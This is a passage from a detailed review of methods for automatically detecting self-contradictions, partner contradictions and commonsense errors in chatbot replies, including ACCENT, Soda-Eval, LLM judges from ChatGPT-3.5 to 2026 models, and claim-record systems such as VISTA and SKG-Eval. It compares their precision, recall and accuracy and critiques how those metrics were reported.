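Ghazarian and colleagues tested ACCENT on two sets of 100 chatbot replies. The replies in DECO, a dataset they built for this purpose, continue conversations between people. Those in ConTurE come from conversations between people and bots. Three people rated each DECO reply from 1 to 5.

This table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings. The correlation is 1 if the replies rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

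| Method | DECO | ConTurE |
|---|---|---|
| FED, a ready-made score for whether a reply is appropriate | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| FED, for whether it is understandable | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| BART, trained to predict the ratings | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| COMET, trained to predict the ratings | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Small neural network that also uses a database of concepts | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| ACCENT | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ACCENT, with events extracted by people | 0.42 | not tested |

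ACCENT was the best automatic method on both sets, but 0.30 is a weak correlation. With only 100 replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The comparison also favours ACCENT somewhat, because the three trained baselines had only about 160 rated replies to learn from, while ACCENT could use all of ATOMIC. Each human rater's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of the other raters' scores.

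Much of the error comes from the first step. The extractor found 55% of the relations that people found, and only 31% of those it reported were right. Sometimes it mixed up the people involved. In a conversation about parents who raised money for their daughter's treatment, it recorded the same person as raising the money and going for the treatment. When people extracted the events instead, the correlation rose to 0.42.

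The later steps also often make mistakes. On a separate benchmark of event pairs, a version of COMET trained for that test scored a sensible pair higher than a senseless one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether a reply violates common sense depends partly on the messages before it. Calling something beautiful is usually sensible, but not when the other person has just had an accident. When Ghazarian and colleagues removed the event pairs that link a reply to the previous message, the correlation on DECO fell from 0.30 to 0.19.

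### Turning a score into a verdict

A correlation doesn't show how many commonsense contradictions ACCENT would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. To use ACCENT as a detector, a developer has to choose a threshold and flag every reply that scores below it. Finch, Paek and Choi gave the need for a threshold as the reason they could not immediately use ACCENT's scores to detect commonsense contradictions, and they had no specialised detector to compare with ChatGPT-3.5 on that label.

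No threshold is obviously right. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the odd remark about winter. A threshold of 0.6 would catch it, but a sensible reply about training for a marathon, which people rated 4 out of 5, scores only 0.01 above that threshold.

Replies with no detectable events cause a further problem, because ACCENT gives them all a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would flag them all, including harmless remarks, and a threshold of 0.4 would pass them all, even the absurd ones. The developer would need a set of replies with yes/no labels to find the best threshold, which might be wrong for another chatbot.

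ACCENT was also not tested on some commonsense contradictions. ABC-Eval's definition includes questions with obvious answers, but Ghazarian and colleagues excluded replies that consisted only of questions.

### Labels written by GPT-4

*Soda-Eval* provides yes/no labels on a much larger scale. John Mendonça, Isabel Trancoso and Alon Lavie had GPT-4 check more than 120,000 responses in 10,000 dialogues from SODA, which GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-4 received the dialogue before each response and a list of error types. It listed any problems with a short comment on each, then gave the response an overall score from 1 to 5. This cost about 13 cents per dialogue.

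In one dialogue, a customer wants a completely different haircut. The stylist suggests starting with a shorter style and adds, "We can always go longer if you change your mind." GPT-4 labelled this a commonsense error because a haircut can't make hair longer. The label is reasonable, although a generous reader might think of extensions or assume the stylist is joking.

The researchers hadn't originally planned a label for unfounded assumptions. In early trials, GPT-4 kept reporting problems that weren't on their list, such as a response that assumed two people were a couple when nothing in the dialogue suggested it. They added an "assumption" label partly to keep such reports out of the other categories. As a result, *Soda-Eval* divides up what ABC-Eval counts as a single error:

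| Reason for ABC-Eval's commonsense label | Closest label in *Soda-Eval* |
|---|---|
| Contradicts common knowledge | Commonsense |
| Is highly illogical | Commonsense |
| Is self-contradictory | Coherence |
| Makes unfounded assumptions | Assumption |
| Asks a question with an obvious answer | No clear equivalent |

The version of *Soda-Eval* used by Petrak and colleagues contains 1,889 errors labelled as commonsense and 1,957 labelled as assumptions. A detector trained only on the commonsense label could therefore miss many of the errors that ABC-Eval's annotators would flag.

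### How often people upheld the labels

To check GPT-4's labels, Mendonça and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 labelled responses. A majority upheld the commonsense label 73% of the time. The published percentages imply that this was 11 of 15 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. All three people rejected the label in only two cases.

The check may also have been too easy, because the annotators saw GPT-4's verdict and decided whether it was correct instead of looking for errors on their own. A second experiment suggests that seeing GPT-4's output can influence people's judgments. Five people rated 100 responses, then saw the problems GPT-4 had reported and could change their ratings. The correlation between their average rating and GPT-4's score, which they were not shown, rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The reported problems may have been real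 ones that the raters had missed, but the raters may also have accepted some that weren't real.

The 73% figure is an estimate of precision, and there is no matching estimate of recall for commonsense errors. Most annotators disagreed with GPT-4 on about five of the 61 responses it had labeled free of problems, but the results don't show which errors it had missed. No one validated the assumption label, which the researchers considered subjective.

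### Detectors trained on Soda-Eval

Mendonça and colleagues used about 86,000 of the labelled responses to train small language models that anyone can download. The models learned to give each response an overall score and explain that score, so they are not designed specifically to detect violations of common sense.

Training helped the models imitate GPT-4. The scores of the best model, Phi-3-mini, had a correlation of 0.30 with GPT-4's before training and 0.59 afterwards. The researchers also read its explanations for responses that contained problems. The share of valid explanations rose from 62% to 77%, excluding those about whether a response was engaging, which is subjective.

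The models did much worse on common sense than these averages suggest. Mendonça and colleagues report that all of them missed many commonsense and coherence errors, though the problems the models flagged were usually real. The paper has no separate figures for common sense.

The improvement was also much smaller when measured against human ratings of older chatbots. Phi-3-mini's correlation with those ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on one dataset and from 0.33 to 0.36 on another. Llama-3-8B, a larger model, got worse on the first dataset. Much of what the models learned may therefore be specific to GPT-4 or to the faults in GPT-3.5's dialogues.

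### Newer work

In 2025 and 2026, no one appears to have published a yes/no detector dedicated to commonsense contradictions in dialogue. The closest is SEEED, a system that Petrak and colleagues tested on ABC-Eval and Soda-Eval. It is meant to recognise error types missing from its training data.

SEEED first has a language model summarise the dialogue, emphasising anything wrong with the last message. Two small models then convert the dialogue and the summary into numbers, and a clustering method groups similar cases. If a group doesn't match any known error, a language model writes a definition for it.

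In one test on ABC-Eval, the training data included no commonsense contradictions. SEEED still correctly classified 63% of those in the test set, but this was only five of eight. The definition generated for the new group was close to the original. It covered replies with serious logical flaws, baseless assumptions, or content that "goes against the general understanding of most people".

SEEED would not work as a detector by itself, because every dialogue in these tests ended with an error. SEEED only had to decide which error it was, so the results don't show how often it would flag a sensible reply.

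Other researchers are working on training data. In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models write new replies for 200 unfinished dialogues, based on up to 12 of ATOMIC's relations, and then evaluate the replies. Such examples might help a system like ACCENT, whose extractor learned from only 307 event pairs written by people.

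### Common sense and facts

The bot's claim about the Chicago dormitory is a borderline case between common sense and fact. ChatGPT-3.5 labeled it a commonsense violation, with the explanation that the dorm was not the largest in the city and that no dorm there had that name.

Finch, Paek and Choi rejected the label. The definition applies only if a vast majority of people would agree that the reply doesn't make sense, and most people would find nothing strange about the bot's claim unless they looked it up. The label does have some justification, since the definition also covers unfounded assumptions and the bot had no apparent basis for its claim.

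A useful general test for telling factual errors from violations of common sense is whether people need to look something up. Anyone can immediately object to the idea of hatching puppies, whereas a false claim about a dorm sounds just like a true one. The two kinds of error also call for different detectors. For factual errors, Finch, Paek and Choi used a system that retrieves Wikipedia articles about the things a reply mentions, picks out ten relevant sentences and compares the reply with them. For common sense, the detector lacks a second statement to compare the reply with, since an encyclopedia is less likely to mention that people don't wish each other a good trip when no trip is planned.

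People also agree more about factual errors than about commonsense contradictions. When one annotator's labels were scored against another's, the F1+ was 67.8% for incorrect facts and 55.6% for commonsense contradictions.

Some researchers don't separate factual errors from commonsense errors. When Mendonça and colleagues compared SODA with the older ABC-Eval chatbots, they counted ABC-Eval's incorrect facts as commonsense errors, so the older bots look worse at common sense than they would under ABC-Eval's own definition.

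Violations of common sense are also hard to separate from nonsense. Petrak and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused commonsense contradictions with ABC-Eval's "uninterpretable" label, which is for replies that are hard to understand. Finch, Paek and Choi instructed ChatGPT-3.5 not to apply the commonsense label to such replies, but people can easily disagree about whether a bizarre sentence has a clear meaning.

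### Whose common sense?

A more basic objection is that common sense differs between people and cultures. Recommending the beach for Christmas Day makes sense in Sydney but little sense in Stockholm. ACCENT's definition of event commonsense also includes social norms, which vary even more. In one of its examples of an error, a bot answers "That is interesting!" when someone mentions losing an arm in a car accident. Hardly anyone would defend that reply, but people disagree about many other remarks, such as asking a stranger what they earn.

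The data comes from a narrow range of people. Ghazarian and colleagues accepted annotators only from English-speaking countries. *Soda-Eval* contains only English dialogues, and its annotators were volunteers from the researchers' own lab. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other cultures, particularly those where people leave more unsaid.

ABC-Eval addresses this objection by counting a response as an error only if a vast majority of people would agree that it is one. Under that rule, recommending the beach for Christmas is not an error, because millions of people would see nothing wrong with it. This is a sensible way to avoid penalising a bot for unfamiliar customs.

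However, the annotators don't seem to have applied the rule consistently. If nine in ten people would reject every reply that one annotator flags, a second annotator should flag about 90% of the same replies, but the actual figure was a little over half. Some of the difference must be due to carelessness, but a large minority of people would probably accept many of the flagged replies. Disagreement between two annotators doesn't show which replies meet the nine-in-ten standard, but asking ten people about each reply would.

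The rule can also hide errors that are obvious to a bot's users. If a bot tells a user in Sydney to expect snow at Christmas, any Australian would notice the mistake, but an annotator in Stockholm might not.

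## Language models as judges of all three errors

DECODE's detectors compare pairs of messages, and ACCENT compares a reply with typical events, so neither can replace the other. A general-purpose language model can in principle judge any error someone can describe to it. Finch, Paek and Choi tested this in 2023, and theirs still appears to be the only study that reports precision and recall for all three errors on the same conversations.

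ChatGPT-3.5 judged the 1,634 bot responses that two people had independently labelled for ABC-Eval, one response and one label at a time. Each prompt contained the dialogue history, a question about the error, the response and a definition, and the model had to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

Finch, Paek and Choi chose this format after trying others on the conversations used to train human annotators, three for each label. When asked to judge a whole conversation at once, the model often judged only some of the responses. Adding the worked examples written for annotators made its verdicts worse. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero because higher settings gave unstable results.

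Language models were attractive as judges mainly because they were cheap. Checking one conversation for one error cost about 2 cents, whereas human labels had cost about 29 cents per conversation each for self-contradiction and partner contradiction, and 92 cents for commonsense contradiction.

### What ChatGPT-3.5 flagged and missed

This table compares the model with the annotators and, for self-contradiction, with a pairwise detector trained on DECODE. Each score is the average of two comparisons, one with each annotator. The rows for people show how well the two annotators agreed with each other.

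| Error | Judge | Responses flagged | Precision | Recall | F1+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | ChatGPT-3.5 | 250 | 14.6% | 35.9% | 20.7% |
| Self-contradiction | DECODE detector | 215 | 22.8% | 49.1% | 31.1% |
| Self-contradiction | People | 101 | – | – | 44.3% |
| Partner contradiction | ChatGPT-3.5 | 79 | 27.2% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Partner contradiction | People | 151 | – | – | 48.8% |
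| Commonsense contradiction | ChatGPT-3.5 | 219 | 43.8% | 29.1% | 34.9% |
| Commonsense contradiction | People | 333 | – | – | 55.6% |

ChatGPT-3.5 flagged two and a half times as many self-contradictions as the annotators did, and about six in seven of those flags were wrong. But it flagged only about half as many partner contradictions as they did, and missed 86% of the ones they found.

The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. In the prompt for partner contradiction, the question is whether the bot is "saying something about Speaker 1" that conflicts with what Speaker 1 has shared. The definition below it also covers the bot asking something the user has already answered. Asking doesn't say anything about the user, so a model that relied mostly on the prompt's question would miss these cases. The definition of self-contradiction includes anything "extremely implausible" given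 the bot's earlier messages, which could easily lead to false alarms. Finch, Paek and Choi didn't test either explanation.

The DECODE detector was better than ChatGPT-3.5 at detecting self-contradiction. It found about 49 of the contradictions marked by annotators with 215 flags, while ChatGPT-3.5 found about 37 with 250. The detector's F1+ was about 50% higher, though Finch, Paek and Choi call the overall difference slight.

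The comparison may put the detector at a slight disadvantage. Blender-Decode had already used a similar classifier to filter its replies, so the contradictions left in its conversations are probably ones that such a classifier tends to miss.

### Why it made mistakes

Finch, Paek and Choi looked for the causes of these errors by reading the model's written reasoning in 360 disagreements with the annotators, 40 for each of nine labels. The most common problem, at 23%, was a lack of knowledge about ordinary human experience. Failure to account for something in the dialogue history made up 14%, and so did departures from the label's definition. In another 9% the reasoning missed part of a response, and in 8% it got the order of the conversation wrong. These figures combine all nine labels, so the percentages could be quite different for contradictions alone.

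ChatGPT-3.5 made a forgotten-history error when it checked whether the question about the younger brother was redundant. It reasoned that the user had not yet said who was older, even though the earlier message was in the prompt. The same error would cause it to miss a chatbot contradicting its partner.

Confusing the speakers has the opposite effect and can create a contradiction where there is none, as in the conversation about the pandemic.

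In the Doja Cat conversation, the model correctly tracked who had said what but missed the contradiction when the bot praised an album by a singer the bot had not heard of. It classed the praise as plausible because the bot was "simply expressing their positive opinion". A judge with poor common sense will therefore miss some self-contradictions, however well it tracks the conversation.

The model gave similar reasoning about the unplanned trip, writing that people commonly wish someone a good trip "even if they have not planned one yet". This explanation is clear and supports the verdict, but its premise is false. A developer who checks only whether an explanation sounds sensible could easily accept it. The model's explanations openly conflicted with its verdicts in only about 2% of the disagreements.

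The analysis counts every disagreement between the model and the annotators as the model's mistake. This probably overcounts its mistakes, since some may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous reply.

Finch, Paek and Choi suggest checking for contradictions or repetition by having the model compare a response with one earlier turn at a time. This would be the utterance-based design with a language model in place of the classifier. It might reduce forgetting, but it wouldn't help with the Doja Cat example, because the model already had both relevant messages and didn't detect the conflict.

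### Why high accuracy means little

ChatGPT-3.5 was less accurate on all three labels than a judge that always answered "no" would have been. Its accuracy, 83.0% for self-contradiction and 88.5% for partner contradiction, looks much better than its F1+.

| Accuracy | Self-contradiction | Partner contradiction | Commonsense contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 93.8% | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 88.5% | 78.0% |
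| One annotator, scored against the other | 93.1% | 90.5% | 81.9% |

The first row follows from how often the annotators flagged each error. They marked an average of 101 of the 1,634 responses as self-contradictions, so always answering "no" is right about the other 1,533, or 93.8%. The same calculation with 151 partner contradictions and 333 commonsense contradictions gives the other two figures.

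Even the trained annotators score below "always no" on two of the three labels. Compared with never flagging anything, each correct flag removes one mistake and each wrong flag adds one:

accuracy = accuracy of always "no" + (correct flags − wrong flags) / all responses

Flagging therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the flags are correct. Of ChatGPT-3.5's 250 self-contradiction flags, about 37 were correct and 213 were wrong. The difference, 176, is 10.8% of all responses, which is the gap between the 93.8% accuracy of never flagging and ChatGPT-3.5's 83.0%. When one annotator's labels are scored against the other's, slightly fewer than half of the flags for self-contradiction and partner contradiction count as correct, so flagging slightly lowers the annotators' accuracy too.

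F1+ also depends on how common the error is. A judge that flagged every response would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the error's frequency. Its F1+ would be about 12% for self-contradiction, 17% for partner contradiction and 34% for commonsense contradiction. ChatGPT-3.5 did hardly any better on the last two, scoring 18.6% and 34.9%.

ChatGPT-3.5's flags were still informative. Of the responses it flagged, 27% were partner contradictions and 44% were commonsense contradictions, compared with about 9% and 20% of responses chosen at random. A developer could use such a judge to find possible errors for a person to check, but not to count a bot's errors.

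### The same test with GPT-4o

A year later, *Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, using the same prompts and conversations. The temperature was 0.8 instead of zero, so some verdicts might change if the experiment were run again.

They report only accuracy, and they scored it more generously, counting the model's answer as correct if it matched either of the two annotators. The questions were yes/no, so whenever the annotators disagreed, the model was marked correct whatever it answered. This happened on 296 responses for commonsense contradiction.

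This rule also helps a judge that never flags anything, because the rule counts it wrong only on responses that both annotators flagged, and there were just 45 of these for self-contradiction. The first two rows of this table apply the rule to Finch, Paek and Choi's published figures.

| Accuracy if a match with either annotator counts | Self-contradiction | Partner contradiction | Commonsense contradiction |
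|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 97.2% | 95.5% | 88.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 86.5% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| One annotator, scored against the other | 93.1% | 90.5% | 81.9% |

The annotators' scores don't change, because each of them has only one other person to match. As a result, ChatGPT-3.5 appears to detect partner contradictions better than trained people, even though it missed 86% of them. Ebubechukwu and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy on partner contradiction, significantly above that of the annotators, and that both models scored significantly higher than the annotators on commonsense contradiction. These results are not good evidence that either model detects these errors better than people do.

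GPT-4o was significantly more accurate than ChatGPT-3.5 on self-contradiction, where it nearly matched the annotators. The two models did not differ significantly on partner or commonsense contradiction.

Part of that improvement must come from fewer false alarms. GPT-4o's accuracy of about 93% means it made roughly 113 mistakes, so it can't have flagged more than about 113 responses that neither annotator had flagged. ChatGPT-3.5 made about 220 mistakes under the same rule. At most 45 of those can be missed contradictions, so at least about 175 were false alarms. We can't tell from accuracy whether GPT-4o also found more of the real contradictions.

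Ebubechukwu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-4o is strong on facts and common sense but struggles with self-contradiction. But in their results, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the annotators on self-contradiction and significantly less accurate than them on incorrect facts. Shil and Samui have since cited the conclusion as a reason for building a new method to catch contradictions between turns. The experiment doesn't support that argument, though there are other good reasons to want such a method.

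### How high a detector could score

The annotators' F1+ of 44.3% on self-contradiction is a useful target. A perfect detector could score higher, because the annotators' figure includes two people's mistakes and the detector's would include only one person's.

Suppose the 1,634 responses contain 101 real self-contradictions, and each annotator finds 67 of them and wrongly flags 34 other responses. If the two annotators' mistakes are unrelated, the second will also flag about two-thirds of the 67 that the first found, or about 44. They will also agree on perhaps one false alarm, for a total of 45, which is the number of responses that both annotators actually flagged.

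A perfect detector would flag exactly the 101 real contradictions. It would match either annotator on 67 of them, for an F1+ of about 66%. Under these assumptions, the highest achievable score is roughly the square root of the agreement between the annotators:

best possible F1+ ≈ √(F1+ between annotators)

This gives about 67% for self-contradiction, 70% for partner contradiction and 75% for commonsense contradiction. These are rough estimates. If both annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a perfect detector would score lower than these figures. A reply like "Have a wonderful trip!" may have no right answer.

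ChatGPT-3.5's F1+ was less than half the annotators' on self-contradiction and partner contradiction, and about a third or less of the estimated maximum. Disagreement between annotators therefore can't explain most of its poor results.

Future studies could reduce the problem by having several people label each response. They could also report separate scores for the responses on which people agree. This would be fairer than marking every answer to a disputed response as correct, as long as the scores included precision and recall.

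### Judges from 2025

ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Mendonça and colleagues tested 12 newer judges for MEDAL, including o3 and GPT-5. The judges read 600 conversations between chatbots and language models playing the user, 100 each in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. They had to decide which of eight problems occurred anywhere in each conversation.

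Common-sense errors were still among the hardest to detect. Even the top judges had an F1+ below 40% on them, and people did significantly better. The judges came close to human performance on factual errors, repetition and uninterpretable text.

In one French conversation, the user spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot suggested removing it with a spatula or a bread knife. An annotator marked this as a lack of common sense. The advice is polite, relevant and free of false statements, so a judge can detect the error only by predicting what would happen to the keyboard.

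Human disagreement doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. In the four languages with two annotators, agreement on common sense, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.66. In three of those languages, the annotators agreed more about common sense than about incoherence.

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than those that don't, mostly because they found more of the problems, but OpenAI's models showed little difference between the two kinds. When Mendonça and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on the same conversations, its verdicts varied, most of all on incoherence and common sense.

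The researchers used GPT-4.1's labels on a much larger collection of conversations to choose a balanced set with many different problems. Errors that GPT-4.1 can't detect are therefore probably underrepresented. If other models tend to miss similar errors, all the judges would miss a larger share of the errors in an ordinary sample than they did here. Their precision would probably also be lower, because problems are rarer in ordinary chat.

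MEDAL labels both self-contradiction and partner contradiction "incoherent", so it has no separate scores for them. The best evidence on how newer judges handle the two comes from Kamoi and colleagues, who tried three other judges on the same 36 conversations on which they compared o4-mini with five people. This table shows how many of the 1,080 turns each of them flagged for the behaviours closest to the three errors.

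| Behaviour | People, on average | o4-mini | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 High | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 6.0 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Misunderstanding | 4.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 2.4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Both versions of GPT-5.1 flagged at least twice as many contradictions as people did and no misunderstandings. ChatGPT-3.5 had made the same kinds of mistake, flagging too many self-contradictions and too few partner contradictions. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini did not share this pattern, so it isn't a general property of language models.

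The numbers are too small to support much more than that. The judges were also looking for ten behaviours, and GPT-5.1 may have labelled some misunderstandings as a different behaviour. It flagged 91 turns as repetition in one version and 72 in the other, while people flagged about 18.

Claude Opus 4 found six contradictions, the same as the human average, but its counts for individual conversations had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human counts. GPT-5.1 flagged more contradictions than people did, but its correlation was 0.29, slightly above the 0.21 between one person and the others. GPT-5.1 may be reasonably good at identifying which conversations contain contradictions but use too low a threshold for reporting them.

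### Error types that a detector has never seen

Petrak and colleagues compared SEEED, their system for recognising unfamiliar errors, with GPT-4o. In different runs, they withheld between a quarter and three-quarters of the error types from SEEED's training data.

On ABC-Eval, SEEED correctly classified 50% to 68% of errors from the withheld types, depending on how many types were withheld. GPT-4o correctly classified 25% to 49%, even though its prompt defined every type and left out only the examples. This suggests that a general-purpose model needs more than definitions to tell such similar errors apart. Choosing among nine labels is also harder than deciding whether a single label applies.

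The results provide almost no evidence of how well language models detect partner contradiction. The ABC-Eval test set contained 44 errors, of which eight were commonsense contradictions, two were self-contradictions and one was a partner contradiction. With only one example, a detector's accuracy on partner contradiction in a single run must be either 0% or 100%. The training set also had few examples, with eight partner contradictions and 14 self-contradictions.

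### Judges from 2026

Tang and colleagues tested more recent judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with RankJudge. A judge reads two conversations based on the same document, one of which contains a single deliberate flaw. To get credit, it has to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. The possible flaws include self-contradiction and forgetting an instruction the user gave earlier, which is close to partner contradiction, but none is a commonsense error.

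Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 21 judges, followed by GPT-5.5. The weakest judges often named the wrong type of flaw. They chose "evasion" (a vague answer that avoids the point) far more often than it occurred, in one case by 42 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro named each type about as often as it occurred, to within two percentage points.

Part of GPT-5.5's success came from judging conversations it had written itself. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first, and the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A developer who uses one model to write test conversations should use a different one to judge them.

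Tang and colleagues studied Opus 4.7's mistakes as a judge and wrote four new prompts to correct them. The prompts included hints about the types of flaw and a request to reason step by step, but none brought Opus 4.7 up to the level of the older Opus 4.6 with the standard prompt. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, often answered too quickly.

RankJudge can't measure how many false alarms these judges would raise, because one of the two conversations always contains a flaw. In ordinary chat, a judge also has to recognise when nothing is wrong, and ChatGPT-3.5 often failed to do this when checking for self-contradiction.

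No one appears to have published precision and recall on the three ABC-Eval labels for models from late 2026. The closest recent result concerns a different question, whether a speaker keeps to an assigned role. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) evaluates spoken dialogue systems that can listen and talk at the same time, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of 140 cases, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time.

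This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. A majority of five people is less erratic than any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. The figure is also an accuracy, so its significance depends on how many speakers kept to their roles. If nearly all of them did, a judge that always answered "yes" would score almost as well.

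## Checking long conversations against a record of claims

An LLM judge that rereads the whole conversation has to search for the one relevant earlier remark again for every new reply. Some newer systems instead keep a record of the speakers' claims and check each new claim against it.

In the invented conversation about pets, a language model would rewrite the user's first message as two short claims that make sense alone, "The user has never owned a dog" and "The user has owned cats," and the system would store both. The model would then extract the presupposition "The user has a dog" from the bot's later question about the dog's age. This presupposition conflicts with the first stored claim.

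Keeping a record of claims could greatly reduce the work of checking a long conversation. If a bot sends 100 messages, comparing every pair of them takes 4,950 comparisons. A judge that rereads the transcript before each verdict reads 10,000 messages in total, counting the user's. A system with a record can extract the claims from each message once and, if it files them by subject, look up only the few on the same subject.

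Extraction also restores missing words and turns questions into statements. Pairwise detectors need separate steps to do this. A model that reads several stored claims together can in principle detect a contradiction among three or more of them.

### A record made of sentences

*VISTA* stores claims as plain sentences. Its designers had in mind chatbots that look up a document before each reply, so it checks claims against that document as well as the record. It works in stages:

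1. **Start the record.** A developer can enter background facts, such as the identity of a virtual museum guide. In the published tests the record started empty.
2. **Extract claims.** A language model reads the assistant's new message, with the earlier dialogue as context, and lists every claim in it. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" gives two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the assistant knew.
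3. **Verify.** The model marks a claim as verified only if the document or the record directly supports it.
4. **Sort the rest.** Each remaining claim is contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (an opinion or personal experience) or an abstention, such as "I don't know."
5. **Update the record.** The system adds verified and out-of-scope claims and discards the others.
6. **Summarise.** It combines the labels into a score for the conversation.

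The fifth stage limits which contradictions the system can detect. "I have a beagle" goes into the record because it is a personal claim. But if the bot claims that beagles live for 30 years and the document doesn't mention lifespans, the system discards the claim for lack of evidence. If the bot later says 12 years, nothing in the record conflicts with that. The record also leaves out the user's messages, so it is little help with partner contradictions. And because the system compares new claims only with those from earlier turns, it has no step for finding a contradiction within one message.

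To test the method on self-contradiction, the researchers took 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without from the model-written examples that Sato and colleagues collected. These dialogues have no documents, so the record is the only evidence. The table gives F1+ for four methods.

| Model | Claims only | Claims and full dialogue | Full dialogue, no stored claims | Plain LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
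| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 60.6% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama-8B | 1.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 67.0% |

The standard version, which verifies claims without the dialogue, did badly with most models. With GPT-5, it found only 38 of the 250 contradictions. Adding the full dialogue to the verification and sorting stages raised that to 216.

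Extracting the claims removed context the models needed, such as the evidence that a chatbot's out-of-town brother and its brother in the city were the same person. It also removed the questions that prompted the claims. GPT-5's performance fell far more than GPT-4o's, possibly because GPT-5 took the claims more literally and allowed for there being two brothers.

With the dialogue restored, the method was more accurate than a plain LLM judge on four of the five models, by about four to five percentage points. It had a higher F1+ on only three of them, because Llama-8B as a plain judge flagged nearly every dialogue and scored 67.0%. Flagging all 500 dialogues would give an F1+ of 66.7%, so Llama-8B's score isn't evidence that it can detect contradictions.

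GPT-5, the strongest model, did better as a plain judge. It found 217 contradictions, one more than with the claims, and wrongly flagged about 20 clean dialogues instead of 36. The record mattered most to weaker models. Taking away the stored claims lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by almost 23 points and GPT-5's by only one. A strong model can apparently find the relevant remark by itself, though this might not hold in a much longer conversation.

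The standard version may also raise many false alarms. Three human annotators checked 140 conversations, including 20 chosen because DeepSeek-V3 had reported a contradiction in them. They found only eight contradicted claims in the whole sample, so at least 12 of those 20 reports were apparently wrong.

### A record made of linked facts

Shil and Samui's system, SKG-Eval, stores claims as a graph. It uses a language model to turn each message into triples like those in Dialogue NLI, such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). Each subject and object becomes a point in the graph, and the relation becomes a link between them, labelled with the turn it came from. If a new subject closely resembles an old one, the system merges the two.

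The system uses no language model after extraction. It compares new links with older ones attached to the same point, using cosine similarity to measure how close their relations are and how close their objects are. It then runs a series of checks and stops at the first one whose condition is met.

| Check, in order | What sets it off | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Only one relation contains a word like "not" or "never", and the objects are similar | 0.95 |
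| Antonyms | The relations are opposites in a fixed list, such as "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
| Numbers | The relations are similar but the numbers differ | 0.92 |
| Single-valued properties | Something that allows one value, such as a birthplace, has two | 0.60 or more |
| Drift | The relations are similar but the objects match only partly | 0.45 to 0.90 |

Between the second and third checks, the system skips pairs it shouldn't compare, such as a statement of fact and a piece of advice. The reply's logical coherence score is 1 minus the highest confidence.

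In one worked example, a bot claims that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The negation check fires, so coherence is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The overall score also includes relevance to the user's message (0.80) and connection to the earlier conversation (1):

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615

The pass mark is 0.60, so this flat contradiction would pass. To prevent that, Shil and Samui cap the overall score at 0.40 whenever coherence is below 0.60.

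That cap makes the drift check harsh. Even its lowest confidence, 0.45, lowers coherence to 0.55, so any reply that triggers the check should fail. But in the same worked example, a harmless remark about carbohydrates gets a coherence of 0.55 and passes, which contradicts the stated rule. The drift check as listed also doesn't test whether a property allows several values, so a bot that has a beagle and then mentions its parrot might fail. The paper mentions a guard against this but doesn't define it.

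The other checks are easy to follow but crude. The number check looks only at whether the numerals differ, so it would flag a conflict between saying that water boils at 100 °C and that it boils at 212 °F, which are the same temperature. The system also ignores conflicts attached to generic words, including "I" and "you". Unless the extractor replaces "I" with a name, the system could miss the contradiction when a bot says it owns three dogs and later says it owns one.

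The system handles revisions similarly. If the user's message contains a word such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" or "instead", the system looks for the facts the user wants to revise and leaves them out of the comparison for that turn. This works for "Please change the slogan," but would probably fail for "A friend is coming too, so we'll be four," which contains none of the listed words.

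Shil and Samui tested the checks on a set of probes and compared them with a GPT-4o judge that could read the whole conversation. These are the F1 scores.

| Type of conflict | GPT-4o judge | SKG-Eval | SKG-Eval without the matching check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 62% | 89% | 41% |
| Antonyms | 59% | 77% | 53% |
| Numbers | 47% | 71% | 49% |
| Drift (two types) | 64% and 70% | 80% and 82% | not tested |
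| Average | 60.4% | 79.8% | – |

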